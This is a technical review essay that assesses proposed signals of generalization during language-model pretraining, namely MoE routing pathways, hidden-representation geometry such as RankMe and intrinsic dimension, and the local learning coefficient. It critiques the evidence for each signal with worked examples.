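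The Pearson correlation between distance and accuracy on ARC Challenge, the science questions, is −1.0000, which looks implausibly strong. A correlation that rounds to this figure means that a straight line explains at least 99.99% of the variation in accuracy. ARC Challenge scores fluctuated between checkpoints even in the much larger models that Heineman and colleagues tested, so a small model's scores seem unlikely to follow any internal measure this closely except by coincidence or error.

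The replication still adds some evidence, because Li and colleagues controlled the training and saw the same direction of change in a second model. They describe OLMoE as the only large public MoE model with full pretraining checkpoints, but Mouzouni used six public checkpoints of another, OpenMoE-8B, taken between 200 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens. Six checkpoints are few, but an independent group could use them for a stronger test by fixing the texts, benchmarks and expected direction before looking at the results.

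### The generalization bound

Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why shared pathways might help. They consider a single MoE layer with a frozen router and experts that learn from n examples. The router determines how similar two inputs are to the learning process:

H(x, x′) = Σ gₖ(x) × gₖ(x′) × Kₖ(x, x′)

The sum is over experts, where gₖ(x) is the weight the router gives expert k for input x, and Kₖ measures how much training that expert on one of the two inputs changes its output on the other. Two inputs that go to different experts have a similarity of zero, because training on one has no effect on the output for the other.

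Let H be the matrix of similarities between all the training examples, y the vector of correct outputs, σ² the noise in those outputs, and λ the strength of a penalty on large changes to the weights. The theorem says that, with probability 1 − δ,

expected error ≤ (C₁λ²/n) × yᵀ(H + λI)⁻²y + (C₂σ²/n) × [Tr(H(H + λI)⁻¹) + log(1/δ)]

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. The trace is the effective dimension, roughly the number of independent patterns that the experts can fit. Li and colleagues argue that it collapses as pathways become more alike, which lowers the bound and triggers generalization.

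The argument leaves out a term in the bound that depends on the correct outputs, and an example with two inputs shows why this matters. Let λ = 1, and suppose each expert treats the two inputs identically. If they go to separate experts, H is the identity matrix and the effective dimension is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If they share an expert, every entry of H is 1, its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the effective dimension falls to 2/3. The omitted term, yᵀ(H + λI)⁻²y, is 0.5 with separate experts. Sharing lowers it to 0.22 if both correct outputs are 1, but raises it to 2 if they are 1 and −1. So shared routing helps when inputs need similar answers and can hurt when they need different ones. A fall in pathway distance doesn't show which kind of sharing has occurred.

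The theorem's assumptions also differ greatly from the conditions of pretraining. It requires a fixed router, while the claim about OLMoE is that the router's choices change in a particular way. Li and colleagues found that router weights converged faster than expert or attention weights, so the router does much of its learning early. The theorem also covers only one layer, and it assumes that the experts' weights stay so close to their random starting values that their outputs are nearly linear in the weight changes. Under that assumption, an expert can't learn new internal features, although learning them is presumably much of what happens in pretraining.

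At most, the bound lets us compare different frozen routers. Li and colleagues tested that case on artificial data, using 16 experts, 200 examples and many random routers. Routers with a larger average edit distance also had a larger effective dimension. They did not report whether routers with a smaller effective dimension made fewer errors on new examples, which is what matters for a signal of generalization.

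### What pathways encode

A token's path through the experts contains abstract information, not just which word is present. Ye and colleagues recorded the top expert for each token in nine consecutive layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Individual experts handled many unrelated tokens, but tokens with exactly the same path often had the same function. One path, for example, grouped the English word "overseas" with two Chinese words of similar meaning. Ye and colleagues also grouped tokens by the part of the hidden state that affects routing, and separately by the part that doesn't. A sample of ten tokens from a group contained 4.3 different tokens on average with the first method and 1.1 with the second.

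This makes it plausible that pathways converge as a model learns shared concepts. But Ye and colleagues followed individual tokens through finished models, whereas Li and colleagues averaged the routing weights over each whole text before comparing texts, which discards the path of each token. Two texts can then have the same pathway even if no token in one followed the same path as a token in the other.

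Li and colleagues also cite studies, some of them their own, in which encouraging similar pathways for related inputs improved other MoE models after pretraining. These studies are better evidence that pathways affect performance than a correlation would be, but they don't show that a fall in pathway distance during pretraining marks when a model starts to generalize.

Routing similarity can also have more ordinary causes. Because a router's scores are a linear function of the hidden state,

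distance between two tokens' scores ≤ (a constant for the router) × (distance between their hidden states)

so tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. Wang and colleagues derived a tighter version and confirmed the pattern in five models. The reverse doesn't hold, since quite different hidden states can also lead to the same experts. In a test with 30 competition mathematics questions, solutions to the same question by different language models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts. Solutions to different questions by the same language model overlapped about as much. The way a solution is written therefore seems to affect routing as much as the problem it solves. A decline in pathway distance among mathematics texts could mean that the model has learned to recognize their format.

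They also found that a model's routing while it reads a prompt poorly predicts its routing while it answers. In one model, pairs of different prompts used nearly identical experts until the model began to generate text. The similarity then stayed high for some pairs and dropped sharply for others. Li and colleagues measured pathways only while OLMoE read training text, whereas success in mathematics or programming depends on what a model generates.

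Some learning may not show up in routing. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored the importance of individual neurons inside the experts in a given domain, combining the weight the router gives the neuron's expert, how active the neuron is, and the size of its effect on the layer's output. In three families of open models, including OLMoE, the ranking of neurons kept changing between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints, with median correlations of 0.84 to 0.94, while the ranking of whole experts was more stable. After pretraining, the neuron correlations rose to nearly 1.00. A model can evidently keep reorganizing the computation inside its experts while using much the same experts.

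Developers would also need to recalibrate any routing signal for each training set-up. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, trained small MoE models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. They measured specialization as routing purity, the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over experts. Across 98 configurations, purity depended heavily on how strongly the load-balancing method pushed for even use of the experts and on how much text it balanced over at once. Balancing each sequence separately forced the router to split text in one language among many experts. A pathway distance that indicates good progress in OLMoE might therefore mean something quite different in a model with other balancing settings. Purity also settled after 25 to 30% of training, so a measure of specialization can stop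 changing well before training ends.

### What a dense model would need

A dense model has no router, so under the definition above, every input has the same pathway. Li and colleagues suggest building "virtual pathways" for dense models but leave the method to future work.

A researcher could adapt the score from Zhou and colleagues to a model without a router by leaving out the routing weight. They could rank the neurons in each layer by how active they are and how much they affect the output, keep the highest-ranked ones for each text, and measure the overlap between texts. But neurons below the cut-off would still contribute to the output, unlike experts that a router doesn't choose, and the result could depend a lot on where the researcher put the cut-off. Pathway consistency would also need a new definition, because there would be no router weights to use as descriptions of the neurons.

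If similar routing mostly follows from similar hidden states, as the results from Wang and colleagues suggest, measuring the hidden states directly may be simpler than tracking pathways. Dense and MoE models both have hidden states, which also contain information that the router doesn't use.

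## The geometry of hidden representations across pretraining

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* gives the most detailed proposal for a signal based on hidden states. Li and colleagues (a different group from Li, Fan and Zhou, who studied OLMoE) estimated how many dimensions the hidden states occupy at each checkpoint. They found that the number fell early in training, rose, and then fell again. They associate the rise with memorizing short phrases and the second fall with generalization. Later studies also found a rise and fall, but the evidence linking this pattern to generalization is much weaker than the evidence that it occurs. The link rests on correlations within a few runs, and the same rise and fall occurs in a toy model that has nothing to generalize to.

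### Effective rank and spectral decay

A developer who wants to measure a checkpoint runs a fixed set of M texts through it and records the top-layer hidden state of each text's last token. If each hidden state consists of d numbers (the model's width), this gives a table F with M rows and d columns. After subtracting each column's average,

covariance matrix = (1/M) × FᵀF

The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the hidden states along one of them. Dividing every eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1. Effective rank, or RankMe, turns the shares into a number of dimensions:

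RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If the hidden states vary equally along four directions, each share is 0.25 and RankMe is 4. If one direction has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, RankMe is about 2.6, even though the hidden states still vary along all four.

The second measure is the spectral decay exponent, α. In language models the eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest, roughly follow a power law:

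i-th eigenvalue ∝ i^(−α)

With α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with α = 2 it has a hundredth. A higher α therefore goes with a lower RankMe. For an exact power law in a model of width 4,096, RankMe would be about 430 at α = 1 and about 5 at α = 2. RankMe also depends on width. At α = 1, a model half as wide would have a RankMe of about 280. α is therefore better for comparing models of different sizes.

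Li and colleagues used 15,000 web text sequences from FineWeb, each up to 512 tokens long, and say that the method needs about 10,000. The number of texts has to exceed the width because M texts can vary along at most M − 1 directions. They list the amount of computation as a limitation, since it grows with the square of the width. But for a model with 7 billion parameters, running the texts through the network takes on the order of 100,000 times as much computation as building the matrix. At up to 7.7 million tokens per checkpoint, the method probably takes more computation than measuring bits per byte on GSM8K, which has fewer than 1,500 test questions.

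### Three phases in Pythia and OLMo 2

Li and colleagues computed both measures for Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and for the OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion. RankMe collapsed during a short first phase, which they call warmup. At step 1,000, OLMo 2 7B was still producing repetitive text unrelated to its context. RankMe then grew two- to threefold while α fell, in the entropy-seeking phase. In the last phase, compression-seeking, RankMe fell and α rose as the variance became concentrated in the leading directions. The last two phases can be called expansion and compression for simplicity. The pattern held across different datasets, text lengths and numbers of texts.

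Warmup coincides with the period in which developers raise the learning rate, the size of the optimizer's steps, from near zero to its peak. Developers set the length of this period, so they know when it ends without measuring RankMe. The collapse may also have little to do with language. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to forecast time series such as sensor readings. When training started from random weights, the model's effective rank, averaged over layers, collapsed from about 440 to 10 within 500 steps. When it started from weights pretrained on language, the effective rank only declined from about 50 to 27. Random weights scatter the hidden states over many directions, so any training that gives these states structure is likely to lower the effective rank at first.

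The later phases are harder to explain away, and an independent group has found them in another model. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) pretrained a 254-million-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens and saw RankMe rise and then fall, while α fell and then rose. The timing of the turning point and the size of the change varied between layers. Li and colleagues found the same sequence of phases in the layers they checked and concluded that tracking the top layer is enough. That is reasonable for checking whether the phases occur, but when the transition appears to happen depends on which layer is measured.

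The number of phases isn't fixed either. Late in pretraining, OLMo 2 7B went through further expansions and compressions. Li and colleagues mention these but do not connect them to changes in task scores. If compression marks a shift to generalization, the model seems to have shifted more than once. A developer in the middle of a run also couldn't tell whether a fall in RankMe was the main compression or a temporary dip.

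### The infinity-gram measure and task accuracy

To link the phases to memorization, Li and colleagues used the infinity-gram version of the distributional memorization measure from Wang, Antoniades and colleagues. An infinity-gram model uses the longest match: if the last four tokens of a question occur in the corpus but the last five do not, the prediction comes from whatever followed those four. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, and the measure compares this with the language model's own probability:

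memorization = rank correlation, across questions, between p(answer | question) from the infinity-gram model and p(answer | question) from the language model

Li and colleagues applied the measure to the trivia questions in TriviaQA. Of the matching phrases, 72% had four tokens or fewer and only 1.3% had more than eight, so the measure reflects agreement with short-phrase statistics rather than recall of passages.

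In five Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, memorization by this measure rose during the expansion, peaked towards its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly during the compression. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions with four options each, improved through both phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed low until about the time memorization levelled off, then rose sharply, so most of the improvement came during the compression. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short-phrase statistics during the expansion and learn to use longer contexts during the compression.

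The peak in memorization fits what Michaelov and colleagues found when they compared model predictions with n-grams, and it is good evidence that the models stop moving closer to short-phrase statistics at some point. The later rise in TriviaQA accuracy is harder to interpret because SciQ offers four options, while TriviaQA requires the model to produce the whole answer. As with ten-step problems, accuracy on whole answers can jump late even if the model improves steadily, so the difference in scoring alone could explain the delay.

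Trivia questions are also a doubtful test of generalization. A model can name a novel's author without looking it up only if it learned the fact from its training text. Wang and colleagues found that, on trivia, larger models did better and also agreed more with corpus statistics. The late rise may therefore reflect the model storing more facts, which is a kind of memorization. The infinity-gram measure would miss much of this memorization because it relies on the few tokens just before the answer, and a corpus can state the same fact in different words.

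For SciQ, Li and colleagues report how accuracy correlates with the two geometric measures across checkpoints:

| Model | Correlation of accuracy with α | Correlation of accuracy with RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.81 | −0.76 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.67 | −0.71 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.69 | −0.64 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.84 | −0.89 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.84 | −0.84 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.54 | −0.62 |

The published p-values imply 20 checkpoints for each Pythia model and about 76 for OLMo 2 1B, far more than the four to six probably used for the pathway correlations. The direction is also the same in all six models. But the p-values don't account for the dependence between successive checkpoints, and because accuracy rose fairly consistently, the step count would probably correlate with accuracy more strongly than either measure does.

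The signs of these correlations are less informative than they look. SciQ accuracy also improved during the expansion, when RankMe was rising, so the two must have been positively correlated within that phase. The overall correlation is negative only because of how the checkpoints are spread over the phases. For example, Li and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B in a separate experiment and describe the model's RankMe as increasing with longer pretraining, although the table shows lower RankMe at checkpoints with higher accuracy. The most likely explanation is that the two results cover different stretches of the run.

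### A toy model of expansion and compression

Li and colleagues looked for the cause of the phases in a model small enough to analyse. The model multiplies each input by a matrix to get d features, multiplies the features by a second matrix to get a score for each class, and turns the scores into probabilities. The classes stand for tokens, and the features stand for the top-layer hidden state. Training minimizes the same loss as language model pretraining.

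The toy model goes through all three phases if some classes are much more frequent than others and there are fewer features than classes. It first separates the frequent classes. Its features then spread out as its predictions for those classes become more confident, which raises the effective rank. Finally, it starts to separate the rare classes, reusing existing directions because it has no unused dimensions. The strongest direction grows most, and the effective rank falls.

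In the toy model, the effective rank fell only when both conditions held. It kept growing when the classes were equally frequent. It also kept growing with three features for four classes, because only the differences between the four scores affect the probabilities and three features are enough to represent them. Replacing the usual loss with squared error also removed the compression. Real language models meet both conditions, since some tokens are far more common than others and a vocabulary of 50,000 or more tokens has to fit into at most a few thousand dimensions. The toy model is therefore a plausible explanation of why the phases appear in different model families.

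The mathematics supports the account less well than the simulation does. Li and colleagues prove that the strength s of each direction (the square root of its variance, up to a constant) changes at the rate

ds/dt = η × g × s

where η is the learning rate and g depends on how the model's remaining errors line up with that direction. They describe this as a bias towards dominant directions. But if g were the same for every direction, all of them would grow by the same percentage, their shares of the variance would stay the same, and RankMe would not change. Compression requires a larger g for the dominant directions. That happened in the simulation, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

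More importantly, the toy model cannot generalize. Li and colleagues assume that its inputs share no features, so learning one example doesn't change the output for another. They acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic, and they never test the model on new examples. Its representations still expand and compress, so those changes can't by themselves be evidence of generalization. In this account, compression occurs when a model fits rare classes into limited space. For a language model, the rare tokens could well be the names and other uncommon words that trivia answers often contain. That would explain the late improvement on TriviaQA about as well as the use of longer contexts does.

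### High-variance directions and useful ones

RankMe depends most on the directions with the largest variance, but these matter little for SciQ. When Li and colleagues removed the top ten directions from the hidden states of six models, accuracy changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. Pythia 1B went from 83.8% to 84.9%, and OLMo 2 7B from 97.0% to 96.6%. Removing the top 50 had no larger effect. Keeping only the top ten reduced accuracy to between 16% and 23%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and keeping only the top 50 gave 31% to 33%.

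Li and colleagues conclude that a measure should use the full spectrum instead of only the leading directions. RankMe does, but it weights each direction by its variance, so changes in directions the model doesn't need can dominate the result. Suppose there are four directions and the first has twice the variance of each of the others. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and RankMe is 3.8. If the first direction's variance grows to seven times that of each of the others, RankMe falls to 2.6, although the other three directions have not changed. A developer would see compression even if everything the model needed for the task had stayed the same. Measuring RankMe again without the top 10 or 50 directions would show how much of the published decline comes from those directions.

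*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) raises the related concern that a measure can depend on the coordinates a network happens to use. If a model's top-layer hidden states vary along only two directions, with equal variance, RankMe is 2. Multiplying one direction by 10 and dividing the matching output weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but it makes the ratio of the variances 100 to 1 and lowers RankMe to 1.06. Pretraining does not rescale a network this arbitrarily, but it does change the size of the output weights and hidden states, which could account for part of any trend in RankMe.

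### Intrinsic dimension

RankMe counts the perpendicular directions along which the data vary, while intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the data lie. The two can differ greatly. In Nanda and colleagues' addition network, each number corresponds to one point on each of five circles, one circle per frequency. If all five circles had the same size, the representations would vary equally along ten perpendicular directions, and RankMe would be 10. The intrinsic dimension would still be 1, because a single coordinate, the number itself, is enough to locate any representation.

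Estimates of intrinsic dimension use the distances between neighbouring points. In D dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows like r to the power D, so with a higher D the second-nearest neighbour tends to be only slightly farther away than the nearest. The TwoNN estimator turns this into

D = 1 / (average of ln(distance to second neighbour / distance to nearest neighbour))

An average of 0.05 gives a dimension of 20. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) applied TwoNN to each layer of six models with widths between 768 and 2,048. The highest estimate in each model was about 19 to 22, or 1 to 3% of the width. These estimates are far below typical effective ranks. For example, Roger and colleagues measured an effective rank of about 165 on ordinary text for their pretrained model, which has a width of 1,024.

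The best evidence that intrinsic dimension can show when a model generalizes comes from small models. In the grokking experiments in *Less is More* (2025), the average local dimension of the training data fell as held-out accuracy rose. This happened in every run, even though the random seed can strongly affect when grokking begins, so the dimension must contain information that the step count lacks. But it fell at the same time as accuracy rose, so it gave no advance warning, unlike restricted loss in Nanda and colleagues' network.

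The evidence for large models is thinner. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found a lower last-layer dimension in Llama models that performed better, but describes it as only a weak proxy for generalization. It compared finished models, so it provides no evidence about when the dimension changes during training. According to *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Lee and colleagues (2025) followed both intrinsic and linear dimension during training. Intrinsic dimension tracked how a model combines the meanings of words, while linear dimension, which RankMe measures, tracked more superficial properties of the text. If that holds generally, a turning point in RankMe may not coincide with the change that developers care about.

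Intrinsic dimension also depends on the choice of texts. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, compared hidden states for texts ending in nouns and texts ending in prepositions. The noun texts had a much higher dimension in nearly every layer, but the sample had more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 texts per word, the preposition texts had the higher dimension.

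The explanation is that hidden states for the same final word cluster together. An estimator that compares a point with its k nearest neighbours stays inside one word's cluster if there are more than k texts per word, and otherwise reaches into the clusters of other words. With N texts in total, it therefore begins to measure something different once the number of distinct words reaches

N / k

For 10,000 texts and k = 128, the change comes at about 78 words. Osman and colleagues confirmed this prediction at six values of k.

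Li and colleagues used the same texts for every checkpoint, which keeps the mix of words constant. This only partly solves the problem, because the clusters can still become looser or tighter during training. In Osman and colleagues' main model, the share of near neighbours with the same final word was nearly 1 in early layers but fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in late layers for the most varied samples. If a similar change occurs between checkpoints, the estimate could move from one regime to the other even if the model's abilities stay the same.

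### Compression measured as information

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, found expansion followed by compression with a measure based on information instead of dimensions. They estimated how much the hidden states reveal about the input tokens, which they call complexity, and about the tokens that come next, which they call expressivity. To do this, they scaled each hidden state to length 1 and recorded how evenly the states spread over a set of random reference points. Information about the input is the overall spread minus the average spread among states that share an input token. They then computed

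optimality = expressivity / complexity

A value near 1 means that the model keeps little information about its input beyond what helps to predict the next tokens.

In OLMo 2 7B and 32B, expressivity rose first, and complexity began to fall at about the time the loss started to level off. OLMo 2 1B completed the rise in expressivity but then oscillated and slowly moved away from optimal compression. Li and colleagues, however, found compression in Pythia models with as few as 160 million parameters. The two groups may still agree about OLMo 2 1B, because Li and colleagues also report that its RankMe rises with longer pretraining.

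Across 47 finished models from six families, optimality had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average benchmark performance. Complexity correlated at −0.38, and expressivity showed no significant correlation. This is encouraging because Conklin and colleagues computed these measures from general web text, not from the benchmark questions. But the families also differ in training data and methods, and a comparison of finished models doesn't show when any of them improved. Conklin and colleagues suggest stopping pretraining when optimality no longer improves, but leave testing this to future work.

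They also acknowledge an older dispute about whether compression causes generalization. Researchers had proposed the same two phases for small image networks and suggested that it does. Critics replied that compression could depend on the network's activation function, and that networks can generalize without compression.

### Whether lower rank means a better model

The experiment by Cheng and colleagues offers some support for the idea that compact representations are better. They first trained copies of their model on different kinds of artificial data, then pretrained all of them on the same web text. The copy that began with formal logic had the lowest RankMe during the compression phase. It finished with an average accuracy of 87.4% on 17 language tasks, compared with 77.3% for a model that started from random weights. Their perplexities (the exponential of the loss) were almost the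 same, at 11.07 and 11.18. A copy that began with nested brackets and similar patterns also had a perplexity of 11.07 but scored only 80.3%.

So RankMe identified the best model when the loss did not. But the comparison covers only four models with one full run each, and logic training could have separately improved the scores and lowered the rank. Cheng and colleagues also kept only the tasks on which at least one model reached 80% accuracy, so the result may not extend to harder tasks.

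In other cases, a lower rank went with worse performance. When Roger and colleagues trained their language model on time series, its effective rank on ordinary text fell from about 165 to 25 as it lost its ability to predict that text. Li and colleagues found mixed results for reinforcement learning after pretraining, on problems whose answers a program can check. This training lowered RankMe, and the resulting model solved more competition mathematics problems than its predecessor with 16 attempts per problem but fewer with 256.

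The most systematic test is by Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained 108 small models, with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters, and varied the batch size, weight decay, learning rate and amount of text. They mainly analyzed the spectrum of the output weights, but they also measured the effective rank of last-token hidden states. They calculated it from singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues. The shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 in the earlier example would then give an effective rank of 3.6 instead of 2.6, so their numbers are not directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues.

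Differences in model size and training accounted for nearly all of the correlation between effective rank and loss. Models with a lower effective rank tended to have a lower loss, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but with the training settings held constant, the correlation was −0.12 and not statistically significant. Adding effective rank to a prediction based on size, compute and the number of tokens explained less than 1% more of the variation in loss. The learning-rate schedule also affected the geometry. Models whose learning rate stayed higher at the end of training had a lower effective rank but a higher loss, the opposite of what one would expect if compression, meaning a lower effective rank, indicated a better model.

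Kulkarni and colleagues compared finished models that are far smaller than those in which Li and colleagues found the phases, so a turning point in RankMe could still mark when a change happens within one run. But their results make it unlikely that a RankMe value from one run could serve as a threshold in another. Kulkarni and colleagues also reverse what Li and colleagues found when they summarize earlier work, linking low effective rank to n-gram memorization and high effective rank to generalization. Both papers nevertheless imply that a falling effective rank is not enough reason to stop training. Kulkarni and colleagues advise developers not to stop for that reason alone, and in the Pythia models, accuracy on SciQ and TriviaQA was still improving while effective rank fell.

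## Signals read from the weights and the loss landscape

Expert routing and hidden states both depend on the texts a developer runs through the model. Two other proposed signals start from the weights. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how freely the weights around a checkpoint can change before the loss rises. Computing it still requires some text, but anyone who can download a checkpoint can calculate the spectra of its weight matrices without any. In small networks, both signals have changed at about the same time as changes in what the network had learned. But the LLC has both risen and fallen while models were developing new abilities. The exponent that summarizes a weight spectrum fell when two networks began to generalize, then rose again in one of them when that network lost much of its ability to generalize. Also, all the experiments below that followed these signals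 through training used networks far smaller than OLMoE.

### What the LLC measures

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced the LLC as a measure of a network's complexity. Take weights at which the loss has a local minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As the tolerance ε shrinks towards zero,

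V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the LLC. (Some landscapes add a logarithmic factor.)

Two losses with a single weight w illustrate this. A loss of w² stays within ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, a range of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. For a loss of w⁴, the range has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the range tenfold for w², from 0.2 to 0.02, but only about threefold for w⁴, from 0.63 to 0.2. A lower LLC means that the landscape is more degenerate, with more ways to change the weights with almost no increase in the loss. λ does not depend on steepness, so it is still 1/2 for a loss of 100w², where the range is a tenth as long as for w² at every ε but shrinks at the same rate.

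When weights affect the loss independently, their contributions to the LLC add. A loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, and a weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. The LLC is therefore a little like half the number of weights the network uses. One would expect it to be higher for a network that has memorized answers than for one that has learned a rule, as with the compressed file sizes DeMoss and colleagues measured.

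The underlying theory, Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, concerns Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner that has seen n examples favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ ln n

Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower than another but an LLC that is 50 higher. The simpler solution has the lower total until n reaches about 55,000, when the learner switches to the more complex one. This could explain why learning happens in stages, but it predicts that the LLC will rise. The total could also drop if the LLC fell while the loss stayed the same, which is closer to what happens in grokking. Pretraining is not Bayesian inference, so how far the theory applies to it is an open question.

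### Estimating it by sampling

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead disturb the weights and measure how much the loss rises:

LLC estimate = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the checkpoint)

Here β controls how far the sampler strays, with smaller values allowing higher losses. The sampler starts at the checkpoint and takes many small steps, each of which combines a gradient step on a batch of data, a pull back towards the checkpoint, and random noise. In the long run, it visits weights with a probability proportional to

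exp(−nβ × loss − (γ/2) × squared distance from the checkpoint)

where γ is the strength of the pull. Without the pull, the average loss is 1/(2nβ) for the loss w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, so the formula gives exactly 1/2 and 1/4.

The theory sets β to 1/ln n. Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices and are among the few networks whose true LLC is known. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. The researchers also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Most runs reached zero training loss, but runs with higher test accuracy had a lower LLC. So the LLC can distinguish between networks that fit their training data equally well. It may do so only because the training settings affect both the LLC and the accuracy, as Kulkarni and colleagues found for effective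 rank. The true LLC of ResNet18 is also unknown, and Lau and colleagues recommend comparing only relative values between similar models.

Language models need different sampler settings, which change what the estimate means. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint of a small language model. They calculated nβ from their batch size of 100, which gives 21.7. The theoretical value for a million training sequences would be about 72,000. They set γ to 100. For a single weight with a loss of hw²/2, where h is the curvature, the formula then gives

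estimate = ½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

At these settings, the estimate is 0.48 for a curvature of 100 but 0.09 for a curvature of 1, although the true LLC is 1/2 in both cases. The estimates therefore partly reflect curvature, which the LLC itself ignores. Curvature can't fully explain their results, because in a second model, described below, curvature and the estimated LLC sometimes moved in opposite directions. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that even the definition of the LLC requires choosing how large a neighbourhood of the weights to consider.

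Another difficulty is that a mid-training checkpoint is not at a minimum, so the sampler could move to weights with a lower loss and produce a meaningless estimate. Hoogland and colleagues got stable values when the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough, but they say that why this works is an open problem.

### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues' language model had about 3 million parameters in two layers, which contained attention heads but none of the feed-forward blocks that most transformers have. They trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a public text corpus. To find stages, they smoothed the curve of LLC estimates and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed a boundary wherever the curve was flat, which meant a slope of zero or a local low in its size below a set tolerance. They then looked for changes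 in the model that coincided with each stage:

| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned two-token statistics |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common longer phrases and began to use token positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to focus on the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, which continue repeated text, formed |
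| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

At the end of LM1, the model's predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best possible match to two-token statistics. During LM4, it became much better at predicting late tokens in a text than early ones, a sign that it was using the earlier text. This sequence is close to the shift that developers want to date, because the first two stages consist mostly of learning short-phrase statistics, while an induction head can continue a sequence that never occurred in the training data. The LLC added information about the stage boundaries, which were hard to see in the loss.

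The direction of change in the LLC is harder to interpret. The LLC fell during LM3, when the parts of the induction circuit were starting to form, and Hoogland and colleagues have no firm explanation. Their other model, a transformer with about 50,000 parameters, shows that a fall doesn't always mean generalization. Each input contained examples of a linear relationship, which the model had to infer to predict the next value. It learned to do this for new relationships between steps 1,000 and 40,000, while the LLC rose. The LLC then fell sharply between steps 40,000 and 320,000, as the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. So the model became simpler as it specialized in its training distribution, which is nearly the opposite of what the arithmetic experiments would suggest.

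### Were the stages matched to events afterwards?

The most serious objection to the stage results is that the researchers found the boundaries first and then searched for events to match them. A model changes in many ways over several thousand steps, so a search through enough measures will probably turn up something in each interval. The search found nothing for LM5, which covers two-thirds of the run. The boundaries also depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance and the logarithmic time scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites several recent calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable, reproducible claims, and a list of stages explained after the fact does not yet meet that standard.

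One good reply is that the procedure finds boundaries without human judgement once its settings are fixed. Another is that the first four stages appeared in all five runs that Hoogland and colleagues trained from different random seeds, so the boundaries are unlikely to be accidents of one run. In three of the runs, LM5 split into further stages, but the estimates are noisy that late in training. The repetition doesn't show that the LLC would reveal when an unfamiliar ability had arrived, because all five models had the same architecture and training data.

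In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) later found an unexpected structure in the same model using a related measure called a susceptibility. They disturbed the weights of one attention head at a time and recorded how the loss on a particular token varied with the overall loss. The model has 16 heads, so each token in its context gets 16 numbers. On a map that places tokens with similar numbers close together, spaces and line breaks formed a separate group, which they connect to a mechanism for counting such tokens. The group was visible in four models trained with different random seeds.

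This partly answers the objection. Spacing was one of eight token categories the researchers had chosen beforehand, but its importance was a surprise. However, the discovery came from susceptibilities, not from the LLC curve. Some of the spacing tokens separated from the rest between steps 900 and 9,000, which spans two stages, so the result does not test either boundary precisely.

A stronger test would use a task whose stages are known in advance. Parley (2026) provides such a task in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, but does not measure the LLC. Parley generated sentences from an artificial grammar and calculated the expected loss for a model that used only the last few tokens, and for models that also worked out successive levels of the hidden sentence structure. When transformers were trained to predict the last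 token, their loss plateaued near the calculated values. Parley tested them on one sentence structure that made up about one in 8,000 training examples but allowed some 10¹⁶ different sentences, so success required generalization. An LLC curve that flattened at each plateau, without any tuning to make it do so, would be much better evidence than another set of stages interpreted afterwards.

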